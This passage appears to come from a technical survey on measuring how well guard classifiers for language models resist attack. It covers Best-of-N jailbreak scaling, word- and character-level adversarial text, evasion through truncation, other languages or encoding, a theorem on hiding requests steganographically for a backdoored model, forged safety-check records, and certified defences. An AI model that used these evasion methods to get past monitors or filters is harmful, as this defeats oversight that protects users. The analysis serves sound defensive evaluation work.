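| 5% for every attack | 5% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% for half, zero for half | 5% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| A continuous spread, with many close to zero | 5% | 44% | 71% | 90% |
| 100% for one attack in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third row uses a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 0.5 and 9.5. It matches the second row at one try and at 20, but the two are 40 points apart by 1,000 tries. The long-run result depends on whether the hardest attacks have a miss rate of zero or a very low one.

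If a classifier has 95% recall, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries at the same attack succeeds between 5% and 64% of the time, on average across attacks. The rate is 64% if every attack has the same 5% chance of being missed on each try. It is 5% if the classifier always misses 5% of attacks and always catches the rest, because retrying then makes no difference. A held-out test set can't narrow that range if it contains each attack in only one wording. The tester would have to submit many rewordings of each attack and report a separate miss rate for each attack.

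The range applies to an attacker who keeps rewording the same attack. An attacker who picks a new attack at random for each try has a 5% chance of success each time, and therefore a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries, regardless of how the miss rates are spread across attacks. An attacker who knows which half of the attacks in the second row can work, and uses only those, has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

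Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the related case of many different queries to a model, each sent once. If query i produces a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test may not include. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They assumed that the later queries came from the same source as the test queries and that attackers did not adapt.

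### Measured success after many attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurements of repeated attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They repeatedly sent 159 harmful requests to several models, with small random changes to the text each time. They counted a request as successful if any answer contained information relevant to it, and checked the apparent successes by hand. These experiments tested the models' own refusals, usually without a separate guard, so they show how success grows with the number of attempts but not how often guards fail.

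Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. After 100 altered versions of each request, the figure was 41%, and after 10,000 it was 78%. If every request had the same chance of success, 41% after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, practically every request would succeed within 10,000 attempts. Only 78% did, so the requests must have differed widely in difficulty.

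The attempts also had to differ from one another. When Hughes and colleagues set the models to answer with minimal randomness, repeating the same request 500 times hardly helped. With normal randomness, repetition helped more, but still much less than changing the text.

Across most of the models, the average success rate followed an approximate power law:

−log(success rate) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. This looked odd, because the chance that a single request keeps failing should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle with the same data. Each request did follow the exponential curve, but a few had such a low chance of success that they went on failing long after the others had succeeded, and this slowed the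 average. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

A test with few attempts cannot tell these very hard requests from impossible ones. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who records its success rate as zero after 100 failures will underestimate the risk.

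Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct for this by fitting a Beta distribution to the results. If its parameters are α and β, then for large N

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N⁻ᵅ,

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the average rises slowly. They tried to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from 100, using three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a method that took each request's observed success rate at face value. In one case, the true figure was 92.6%, the simple method predicted 77.2%, and theirs predicted 89.4%.

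Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

Extrapolating much further is riskier. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), success rates don't follow a clean power law, and the switch to exponential growth that others reported at very large N may result from the limited number of requests in the test sets. Once the hardest request in a finite set starts to succeed, there are no harder ones left to slow the average. A real attacker may have a request harder than any in the set.

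Newer models show a similar slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while the success rate in a graphical interface reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

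Mistakes by the judge also add up over many attempts. If an automated judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts, even if the attack never works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful, while a language model that assessed the answers' content counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

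The formula for independent tries can also underestimate an attacker who does more than repeat random changes. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their method alone, and 274 when they combined it with another known jailbreak technique.

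## How altering text differs from altering images

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without changing what it shows. Words can't be adjusted by such small amounts, and replacing a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But an attacker trying to get past a guard can rewrite the whole text, as long as the guarded model still does what the attacker wants.

### Steps between words

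A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The gradient gives the direction to move the embedding of "delightful" to lower a classifier's score. A small step in that direction almost always ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token, so the attacker cannot enter the result as text. With an image, the attacker can save the result of such a step as a new picture.

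The gradient can still suggest replacements. Write e(w) for the embedding of token w, and g for the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing w with another token v changes the score by roughly

(e(v) − e(w)) · g.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate this for the whole vocabulary and then run the classifier on the most promising candidates. Running the classifier is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small moves, and the embeddings of different tokens are usually far apart.

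Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this kind of search against a small filter they had trained to flag harmful requests. The filter caught every harmful test prompt in its original form, but none after the search added 12 tokens to the end. The search optimized the tokens only for their effect on the filter's score, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would still have answered the altered prompts.

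Slow searches also make adversarial training take a long time, because it needs a new attack on every training example. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) decided against it for this reason in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The attack they used for testing took more than three hours on 1,000 film reviews.

### No agreed measure of a small change

Researchers who attack images usually limit the largest change to any pixel value. The nearest equivalent for text is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. This distance has little to do with meaning. Changing one letter turns "I would now recommend this film" into "I would not recommend this film", while "Go and see it" is much farther from the original and keeps the recommendation.

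According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), early attacks mostly limited visible changes such as the number of edits, and later ones use measures of meaning. A common measure converts both sentences to vectors u and v and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u · v / (|u| |v|).

Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The attacker must choose the minimum similarity to accept, and this choice matters a great deal.

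Repeatedly replacing a word with a similar one can also lead to a word with a very different meaning. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its near neighbors, then grouped all the words connected by a chain of these links. One group contained 19,122 words, including both "good" and "bad".

An adversarial example must keep its true label. A tight limit on pixel changes ensures this for images, but with text a tester has to check that the label still holds. For example, if someone rewrites the planted sentence in the email from the first section so that it tells the model not to forward the user's messages, the sentence becomes harmless and a guard is right to pass it. A tester who counts this as an evasion overstates the attack success rate.

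### Characters, words and whole sentences

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) sort most text attacks into three families. Here is one example of each, starting from the review "The film was a delight from start to finish."

| Family | Altered review |
|---|---|
| Character | The flim was a deilght from strat to finish. |
| Word | The movie was a joy from beginning to end. |
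| Sentence | I enjoyed myself all the way through. |

People still recognize misspelled praise as praise, but a classifier may not, because a misspelled word breaks into tokens that rarely occur together in its training data. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) tests nine kinds of low-level change, such as running words together or cutting off their last letters. Some reduced the performance of RoBERTa, a widely used encoder, to the level of guessing.

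Sentence-level attacks usually need a model that can paraphrase. Any public chatbot can now do this, but in 2022 Chen and colleagues thought the requirement made such attacks unlikely in practice. Other attacks combine families of attack or add something to the original text without changing it.

Word substitution alone produces a huge number of variants. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are six choices for each position and 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions, including the original. A computer that checked a million versions per second would finish in about a minute. But the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ versions, which would take the same computer about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

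### Searching for substitutes

An attacker needs only one version that works and can often find it quickly. TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. It has three steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
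2. For the highest-ranked word, collect near-synonyms. Discard those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a similarity measure.
3. Try the remaining synonyms. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the score most, and go on to the next word.

For the ten-word sentence, this search takes at most about 60 queries (ten deletions and 50 substitutions) instead of 60 million. It needs fewer queries because it chooses each substitution before moving on to the next word, but this means it can miss substitutions that work only together.

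Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on Google's BERT encoder. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%. The attack changed 13.9% of the words, or about 21 in a review of average length, and queried the model an average of 827 times per review. On real and fake news articles, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%.

### Attacks that changed the meaning

In these figures, an altered text counts as a success if it passes the attack's own similarity checks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their original meaning. They studied TextFooler and an earlier attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones.

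The judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an alteration preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack's averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's successes changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably correct because the new wording is negative.

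A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's alterations. Judges shown a mixture of original and altered sentences could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity for both words and sentences to levels that matched human judgment. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

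| Texts | Meaning preserved, original rules (1–5) | Meaning preserved, strict rules (1–5) | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The similarity limit for individual words accounted for most of the fall. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. The limit excludes most bad substitutes but probably also some good ones, so the success rates under the strict limits may be too low, and they cover only synonyms. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers of the time were relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but do not establish how the classifiers would perform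 against careful paraphrases.

The rules also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the earlier attack because its rules were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules, the earlier one succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules, on the single sentences). TextFooler's search needed far fewer queries, though, averaging 27 against more than 4,400.

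### Attackers who don't need to hide

Chen and colleagues argue that many of these rules are irrelevant in security. Someone who posts abuse on a website wants to get the message past the filter and have readers understand it. Readers may notice odd spelling but still understand the insult. Morris and colleagues make a similar exception for illegally shared documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

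Chen and colleagues therefore rank an attacker's goals, placing evading the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the language fluent. They acknowledge that fluency matters more in some cases, such as spam or fake news, which work better if they look natural.

They tested existing attacks on ten sets of security-related texts, using BERT as the classifier and letting the attacks see only its decisions. They also built a simple attack called ROCKET, which misspells words and adds irrelevant ones, as ordinary users do when they try to get around a filter. These are the results for five of the ten sets:

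| Texts | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler success | BERT-Attack success | ROCKET success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (Enron) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Computer-generated product reviews | 99.1% | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Business emails with sensitive information | 97.8% | 17.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 95.7% | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |

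The classifiers for unreliable news and computer-generated reviews were almost equally accurate, but ROCKET evaded the news classifier in 7.2% of attempts and the review classifier in 97.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates on spam and news to distinctive features of those texts and to the attacks' lack of access to the classifiers' scores. TextFooler, which normally relies on these scores, did much worse in their tests than in those of Jin and colleagues.

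Success in this table means only that the classifier changed its answer. People also rated whether the altered texts still served the attacker, on a scale up to 2. BERT-Attack, a word-substitution method, averaged 0.45 on fake reviews and 0.35 on abusive texts, so many of its apparent successes would have been useless to an attacker. ROCKET averaged 1.78 and 1.98 on the same tasks.

Morris et al. and Chen et al. disagree about the grammar and appearance of altered text, but both require it to keep its meaning. Otherwise, replacing the text with something harmless could count as a successful attack.

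### What an attacker needs from a guard and a model

Behind a guard, the reader is a language model. Write s(x′) for the guard's score on an altered input x′, and τ for its threshold. The input evades the guard if two conditions hold:

1. s(x′) ≤ τ, so the guard lets it through.
2. The guarded model, given x′, does what the attacker wants.

Neither condition depends on how the text looks to people, so it may be ungrammatical, suspicious or unreadable to humans, and it doesn't have to resemble an earlier version. Its appearance matters only if people see the input, for example when the operator sends borderline cases to human reviewers.

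The set of allowed alterations A(x) to an input x is much larger for text than for images. It includes every text that gets the guarded model to do the same thing as x, in any language or format and up to the longest input the model accepts. A tester can't list these texts or define them by their distance from x. The set also depends on the guarded model, so a text that works as an attack on one model may be meaningless to another.

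The attacker is also restricted because a rewording that lowers the guard's score can make the request too vague or garbled for the model to carry out. But models can often understand odd text. Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to many requests after making random changes that would be obvious to any human reader.

Evasion is easier when the guard and the model read the same text differently. If a guard reads only the first 500 tokens of a 5,000-token input and the model reads all of it, an attacker can put the instructions after the first 500, and the guard's accuracy on the part it reads won't help. A guard trained mainly on English may also miss a request in another language that the model understands. The classical Chinese requests that Ming and colleagues found in live traffic exploit the same kind of difference if the model understands the language better than the guard does.

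An encoded request can get past a guard classifier if the model it protects can decode the text and the guard can't. The guard may still catch the request by flagging all encoded text, but this can also cause false alarms, and it works only if the guard can detect the encoding.

### A theorem about guards weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a hidden request need not leave any visible sign. Their result applies to any source G of innocent prompts in which no small set of prompts dominates. For every such G, there exist a language model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than M′ can tell apart from those of G. Generating the harmful prompts takes about as long as generating the innocent ones.

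A fast filter flags nearly the same share of harmful and innocent prompts, so its recall is about equal to its false-positive rate and its AUROC is about 0.5.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. The puzzle's maker chooses two large prime numbers p and q and multiplies them to get n. The solver receives n, a random number r and a large number t, and has to find

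r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. The direct method is to square r, keep the remainder, and repeat this t times. The proof assumes that without p and q nobody can do it substantially faster. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker, who knows p and q, can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short.

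Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n is 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, so a real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits.

The construction hides a request as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
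2. A language model writes an innocent prompt, perhaps a question about gardening. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, and the attacker supplies the string from step 1 in their place.
3. M′ works out which random numbers would have led to this prompt, and so recovers the string.
4. M′ solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter might recover the string too, but it can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, and without the solution the string looks random. The gardening question is then indistinguishable to the filter from any other prompt from G. If a fast filter could spot the difference, it could also quickly tell these strings from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption about the puzzle.

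Two further theorems apply even to filters more powerful than the model, as long as their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Both assume that someone deliberately built a back door into the model for the attacker to use. In one theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that the filter can also see, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

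The main theorem needs no shared secret, but M′ is still an unusual model because it checks every prompt for a hidden message and follows any it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior may be contrived. They prove that such a model can exist, but the proof is not evidence that any model in use works this way. An ordinary model would decode the message only if the prompt included instructions to do so, and the guard could read those instructions.

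Ball and colleagues respond that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't make existing models more likely to obey messages hidden in this way.

The main theorem also does not cover guards about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a guard could use it instead of the untrusted model, and that someone would have to make sure the guard itself was safe. But many developers built the model they are guarding, trust it with ordinary questions and could run a second copy as the guard.

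The theorem also doesn't apply to probes, because it concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals during use. However, it doesn't guarantee that a probe would succeed.

### Guarantees for limited changes

For some narrow kinds of alteration, developers can prove that no evasion exists. Jia and colleagues did this for word substitution, allowing an attacker to replace every word in a film review with any of up to eight near neighbors, provided the result passed a check for plausible English.

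Checking 10³¹ versions of a review one by one is impossible, but a calculation with ranges can cover all of them. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In "delightful but slow", "delightful" scores 2.0 and its lowest-scoring substitute scores 1.2, while "slow" scores −0.5 and its lowest-scoring substitute scores −0.9. If "but" scores zero and has no substitutes, the total can't fall below 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the classifier calls every version positive.

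Interval bound propagation applies this idea to a neural network. It calculates lower and upper limits for each number in the first layer, uses them to calculate the limits for the next layer, and continues to the output. The limits are usually wider than necessary because they combine extremes that no single choice of words would produce, so a review that fails the check may still be safe. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the limits narrow.

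The best of these networks was provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of the reviews. An attack left its accuracy at 75.0%, so its robust accuracy is between those two figures. A network with the same design but ordinary training was 7.9% accurate under the attack. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised this only to 35.2%. The guarantee came with lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, at 81% for the certified network compared with 89% for the ordinary one.

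This method works poorly on larger models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to be useful for BERT. The paper's own method certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Like Jia and colleagues' guarantee, it covers only word substitutions, not inserted or deleted words.

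Kumar and colleagues developed erase-and-check, a procedure that can be used with any filter to defend against insertions. It runs the filter on the whole prompt and then on shortened copies, with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a request, one of the copies is the original request, so the attack can't succeed if the filter catches the original.

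The certified recall is thus at least the filter's ordinary recall on unaltered requests. The ordinary recall was 92% for a prompted Llama 2 model on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and 100% for the small trained filter on 120 of those requests.

The guarantee does not cover requests that the filter misses to begin with, so its coverage depends on the dataset as much as ordinary recall does. With Fomin's probe as the filter, for example, it would cover most of AdvBench but less than half of HarmBench.

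The procedure also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. With d = 20, it checks 21 texts per prompt. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag 19% of benign prompts. The actual rates were about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the trained filter, whose training data included shortened benign prompts. However, ChatGPT wrote all the benign prompts, and real users' prompts might produce more false alarms.

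Protecting against tokens in other positions takes far more computation. If an attacker can scatter up to six extra tokens anywhere in a prompt, the procedure must try removing every possible set of up to six. For an altered prompt of 20 tokens, that makes 60,460 texts to check. In the experiments, the trained filter averaged 28 seconds per prompt with this setting, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check.

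Erase-and-check can recover the original request only if all of its tokens are still there. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that replace or misspell a word, paraphrase the request or translate it. It also doesn't cover attacks that add more than d tokens.

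## Testing guards with fixed sets of attacks

Proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of alteration, such as synonyms or a few added tokens. To learn how a guard handles other changes, a tester has to alter some attacks and see which get through. The easiest way is to write the altered attacks without looking at the guard's outputs, then run the same list against every guard.

### The evasion rate and its denominator

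A typical test has four steps:

1. Send the guard a set of attacks in their original wording and note which ones it flags.
2. Apply a transformation, such as translation or an added sentence, to each flagged attack.
3. Check that each altered attack still serves its purpose.
4. Send the altered attacks to the guard and count those that it now passes.

The result is an evasion rate for that transformation:

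evasion rate = caught attacks that pass after the change / attacks caught in their original wording.

When testers calculate the evasion rate, they leave out attacks that the guard missed even before the transformation, because the transformation didn't cause those misses. But this makes the evasion rate a poor way to compare guards. Suppose guard A catches 60 of 100 original attacks and misses 6 of those 60 once they are transformed, while guard B catches 90 and then misses 18. Guard A's evasion rate is 10% and guard B's is 20%, but guard B stops 72 attacks and guard A stops only 54.

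After the attacks are changed, a guard with recall r on the originals and evasion rate e still stops a share r(1 − e) of all the attacks, plus any that it missed at first but now flags. Reporting r and e together lets readers calculate r(1 − e).

Subtracting instead of dividing has the same drawback. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures a "resilience gap", the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. The gap would be 6 points for guard A and 18 for guard B. The benchmark tests whole models instead of guards. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but it fell for three of them, possibly because the wording of a jailbreak prompted them to refuse.

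Another remedy is to use the same denominator for every guard by altering only the attacks that all of them catch. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) altered only the malicious programs that all nine of their detectors caught. The weakest detector largely determines which programs qualify, so the shared set contains mostly easy cases, and in one month it had only 54 programs. The method also hides differences in recall, so the researchers reported recall separately.

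Testers who make several versions of each attack also have to choose how to count successes. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports both the share of versions that succeed and the share of inputs for which at least one version succeeds. The second measure matters when an attacker can retry. Suppose a tester makes ten versions of each of 100 attacks, and 50 of the 1,000 versions get through. The evasion rate per version is 5%, but the rate per attack could be anywhere from 5%, if all 50 versions come from the same five attacks, to 50%, if each comes from a different attack.

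### Eight systems and one set of attacks

In October 2026, Li and colleagues used a fixed set to compare eight systems. One was Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that answers a developer's questions with probabilities rather than text. Five were general-purpose language models prompted to act as guards: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. The other two were trained guards from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

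The systems had four tasks: flagging harmful requests, finding instructions planted in the output of software tools, choosing between a user's task and an attacker's, and recognizing phishing emails. The researchers prepared 50 attack variants in 13 families, though they didn't run every family on every task. Each system received the same attacker-written text in its own input format. Most conditions had 100 cases.

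These were the results on two of the tasks before any attack:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 61% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 77% | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
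| Llama Guard 3 | not compared | not compared | 52% | 10% |

Jev raised the most false alarms on requests. The benign requests in the test resembled harmful ones, so Jev would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary users' requests. Its false alarms still matter for the attack results, because a guard that flags readily is usually harder to evade.

Jev and the five language models caught 95% to 98% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 caught 30%. Prompt Guard 2 gave nearly all of the planted instructions scores far below 0.5, the threshold for the other systems. It would have caught none at that threshold, so its evasion rate would have had a denominator of zero. After the researchers lowered the threshold, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught about two-thirds of the planted instructions, with 5% false alarms.

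### Answers that change by themselves

Some systems don't always give the same answer to the same input, so an attack can seem to work when the answer would have changed anyway. Li and colleagues therefore sent each unaltered request and email twice more. Jev changed 1% of its decisions on requests, and neither Jev nor Llama Guard 3 changed any on emails. The language models changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their decisions on requests and between 1.5% and 5.2% on emails.

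An evasion rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence against some of the language models but strong evidence against Jev. But the control probably overstates how often a blocked attack would pass on a second try, because it counts changes in both directions and includes benign inputs.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a closer control by sending Jev each unaltered question twice and counting attacks only on questions it answered correctly both times. When they resent those questions unchanged, 0.17% of the decisions flipped.

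### Forgeries that worked on only one task

Eight of the variants that Li and colleagues tried were forgeries, which surround an attack with false data such as the record of an earlier safety check. None of them got a harmful request past Jev, but they got up to 9% of the caught requests past the language models.

The paper's confidence interval of 0% to 0% for these results is too narrow. The researchers used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed cases, so if none of those cases is an evasion, no new sample can contain one. With 79 caught requests and no evasions, the true evasion rate for any one forgery could be as high as about 4.6%.

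Of the emails that Jev had flagged as phishing, two of the same forgeries got 19% and 24% past it, and a combination of the two got 29% past. These rates are well above what chance could explain if the true rate were as low as it was for harmful requests. These forgeries contained a false verdict on the email. Forgeries with only a false claim that someone in authority had approved the email got 3% to 5% past.

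Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. A harmful request either matches a listed hazard or doesn't, whereas an email looks like phishing because of the combination of its sender, links, urgency and tone.

But the decision rules also differed. To pass, a harmful request had to score below 0.35 on every hazard question, while an email had to score below 0.5 on a single question. Most of the harmful requests were also clear cases. Only 5 of the 79 that Jev blocked were within 0.2 of its blocking threshold, so an attack usually had to change Jev's scores a lot to succeed. The phishing result comes from one collection of English emails, and telling these explanations apart would require testing more tasks.

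### One sentence with opposite effects

The highest evasion rate in the study came from adding a single sentence that misdescribed the email's purpose. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had caught without it. Jev missed none, and the language models missed between 0% and 28%.

The same kind of sentence raised Prompt Guard 2's recall on planted instructions from 66% to 100%. The researchers think this happened because a guard trained on injections treats a comment about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, it might also flag harmless text that contains such a comment.

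Llama Guard 3 was already weak on phishing, and the study has no result for it on harmful requests, which Meta trained it to recognize. The 62% is therefore little evidence of how it would perform in its usual role.

On harmful requests, the most successful attack was to ask for a general explanation instead of instructions. It got 56% of the previously caught requests past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 9% past Jev. These may not all be errors, because the new message asks for something less harmful. Whether they are errors depends on how the guarded model would reply, which the researchers did not test.

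The last column of this table, calculated from the other figures, shows how many of the 100 attacks each system still caught:

| System | Attack | Caught before | Evasion rate | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Request for an explanation | 89 | 15% | 76 |
| Jev | Request for an explanation | 79 | 9% | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Request for an explanation | 79 | 56% | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Combined forgery on phishing | 61 | 28% | 44 |
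| Jev | Combined forgery on phishing | 62 | 29% | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Combined forgery on phishing | 64 | 33% | 43 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Misdescribed phishing | 52 | 62% | 20 |

Jev had a lower evasion rate than GLM-5.1 on requests for an explanation but caught fewer of them, as with the invented guards A and B. The difference in evasion rates could be due to chance.

### Errors in the test itself

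One of the transformations was translation into Chinese by a language model. In the first run, the translator silently refused 43% of the requests. The evasion rate was 8% for Jev and between 23% and 38% for the language models, which made Jev look much more robust. The gap disappeared once the researchers had translations of all 100 requests, with rates between 8% and 14% for all six systems.

Many alterations to an input also change its correct answer. Hu and colleagues had language models review 7,802 altered inputs and kept only the 5,586 whose correct answer seemed unchanged.

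Counting only changed decisions can hide smaller effects. In the task where the systems chose between the user's goal and the attacker's, no system chose the attacker's more than 1% of the time. But the injection raised Jev's average probability for the attacker's choice by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise among the language models. Li and colleagues leave open whether the injection really influences Jev more, or whether Jev's probabilities simply move more readily when they are very low.

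### A small search

Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test on harmful requests. For each system, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and added phrases from a list of nine. They kept the phrases that helped and made at most eight queries per request. This got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the search used only the systems' decisions, not their probabilities, it succeeded for 4 requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. If the two systems were equally easy to evade, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But most of the phrases came from attacks that already worked on language models, which favored Jev. GPT-6 Astra also changed 7.5% of its decisions on repeated requests, so with up to eight queries per request, it had several chances to pass a request for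 reasons unrelated to the phrases.

The search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents, compared with about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. An attacker could therefore run a much more extensive search against Jev in the same time.

### Why one robustness score is not enough

A robustness figure applies to a particular guard, task and family of attacks. Changing any one of these can change the result completely, as it did for Jev when the forgeries were used on a different task. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. Altered text evaded them at rates that varied widely by detector and by kind of alteration.

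A single system can resist some families of attack much better than others. Hu and colleagues found that paraphrases, synonyms and reordered options changed at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, while flawed arguments for a wrong answer changed 77.2%. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on whole models. The average success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

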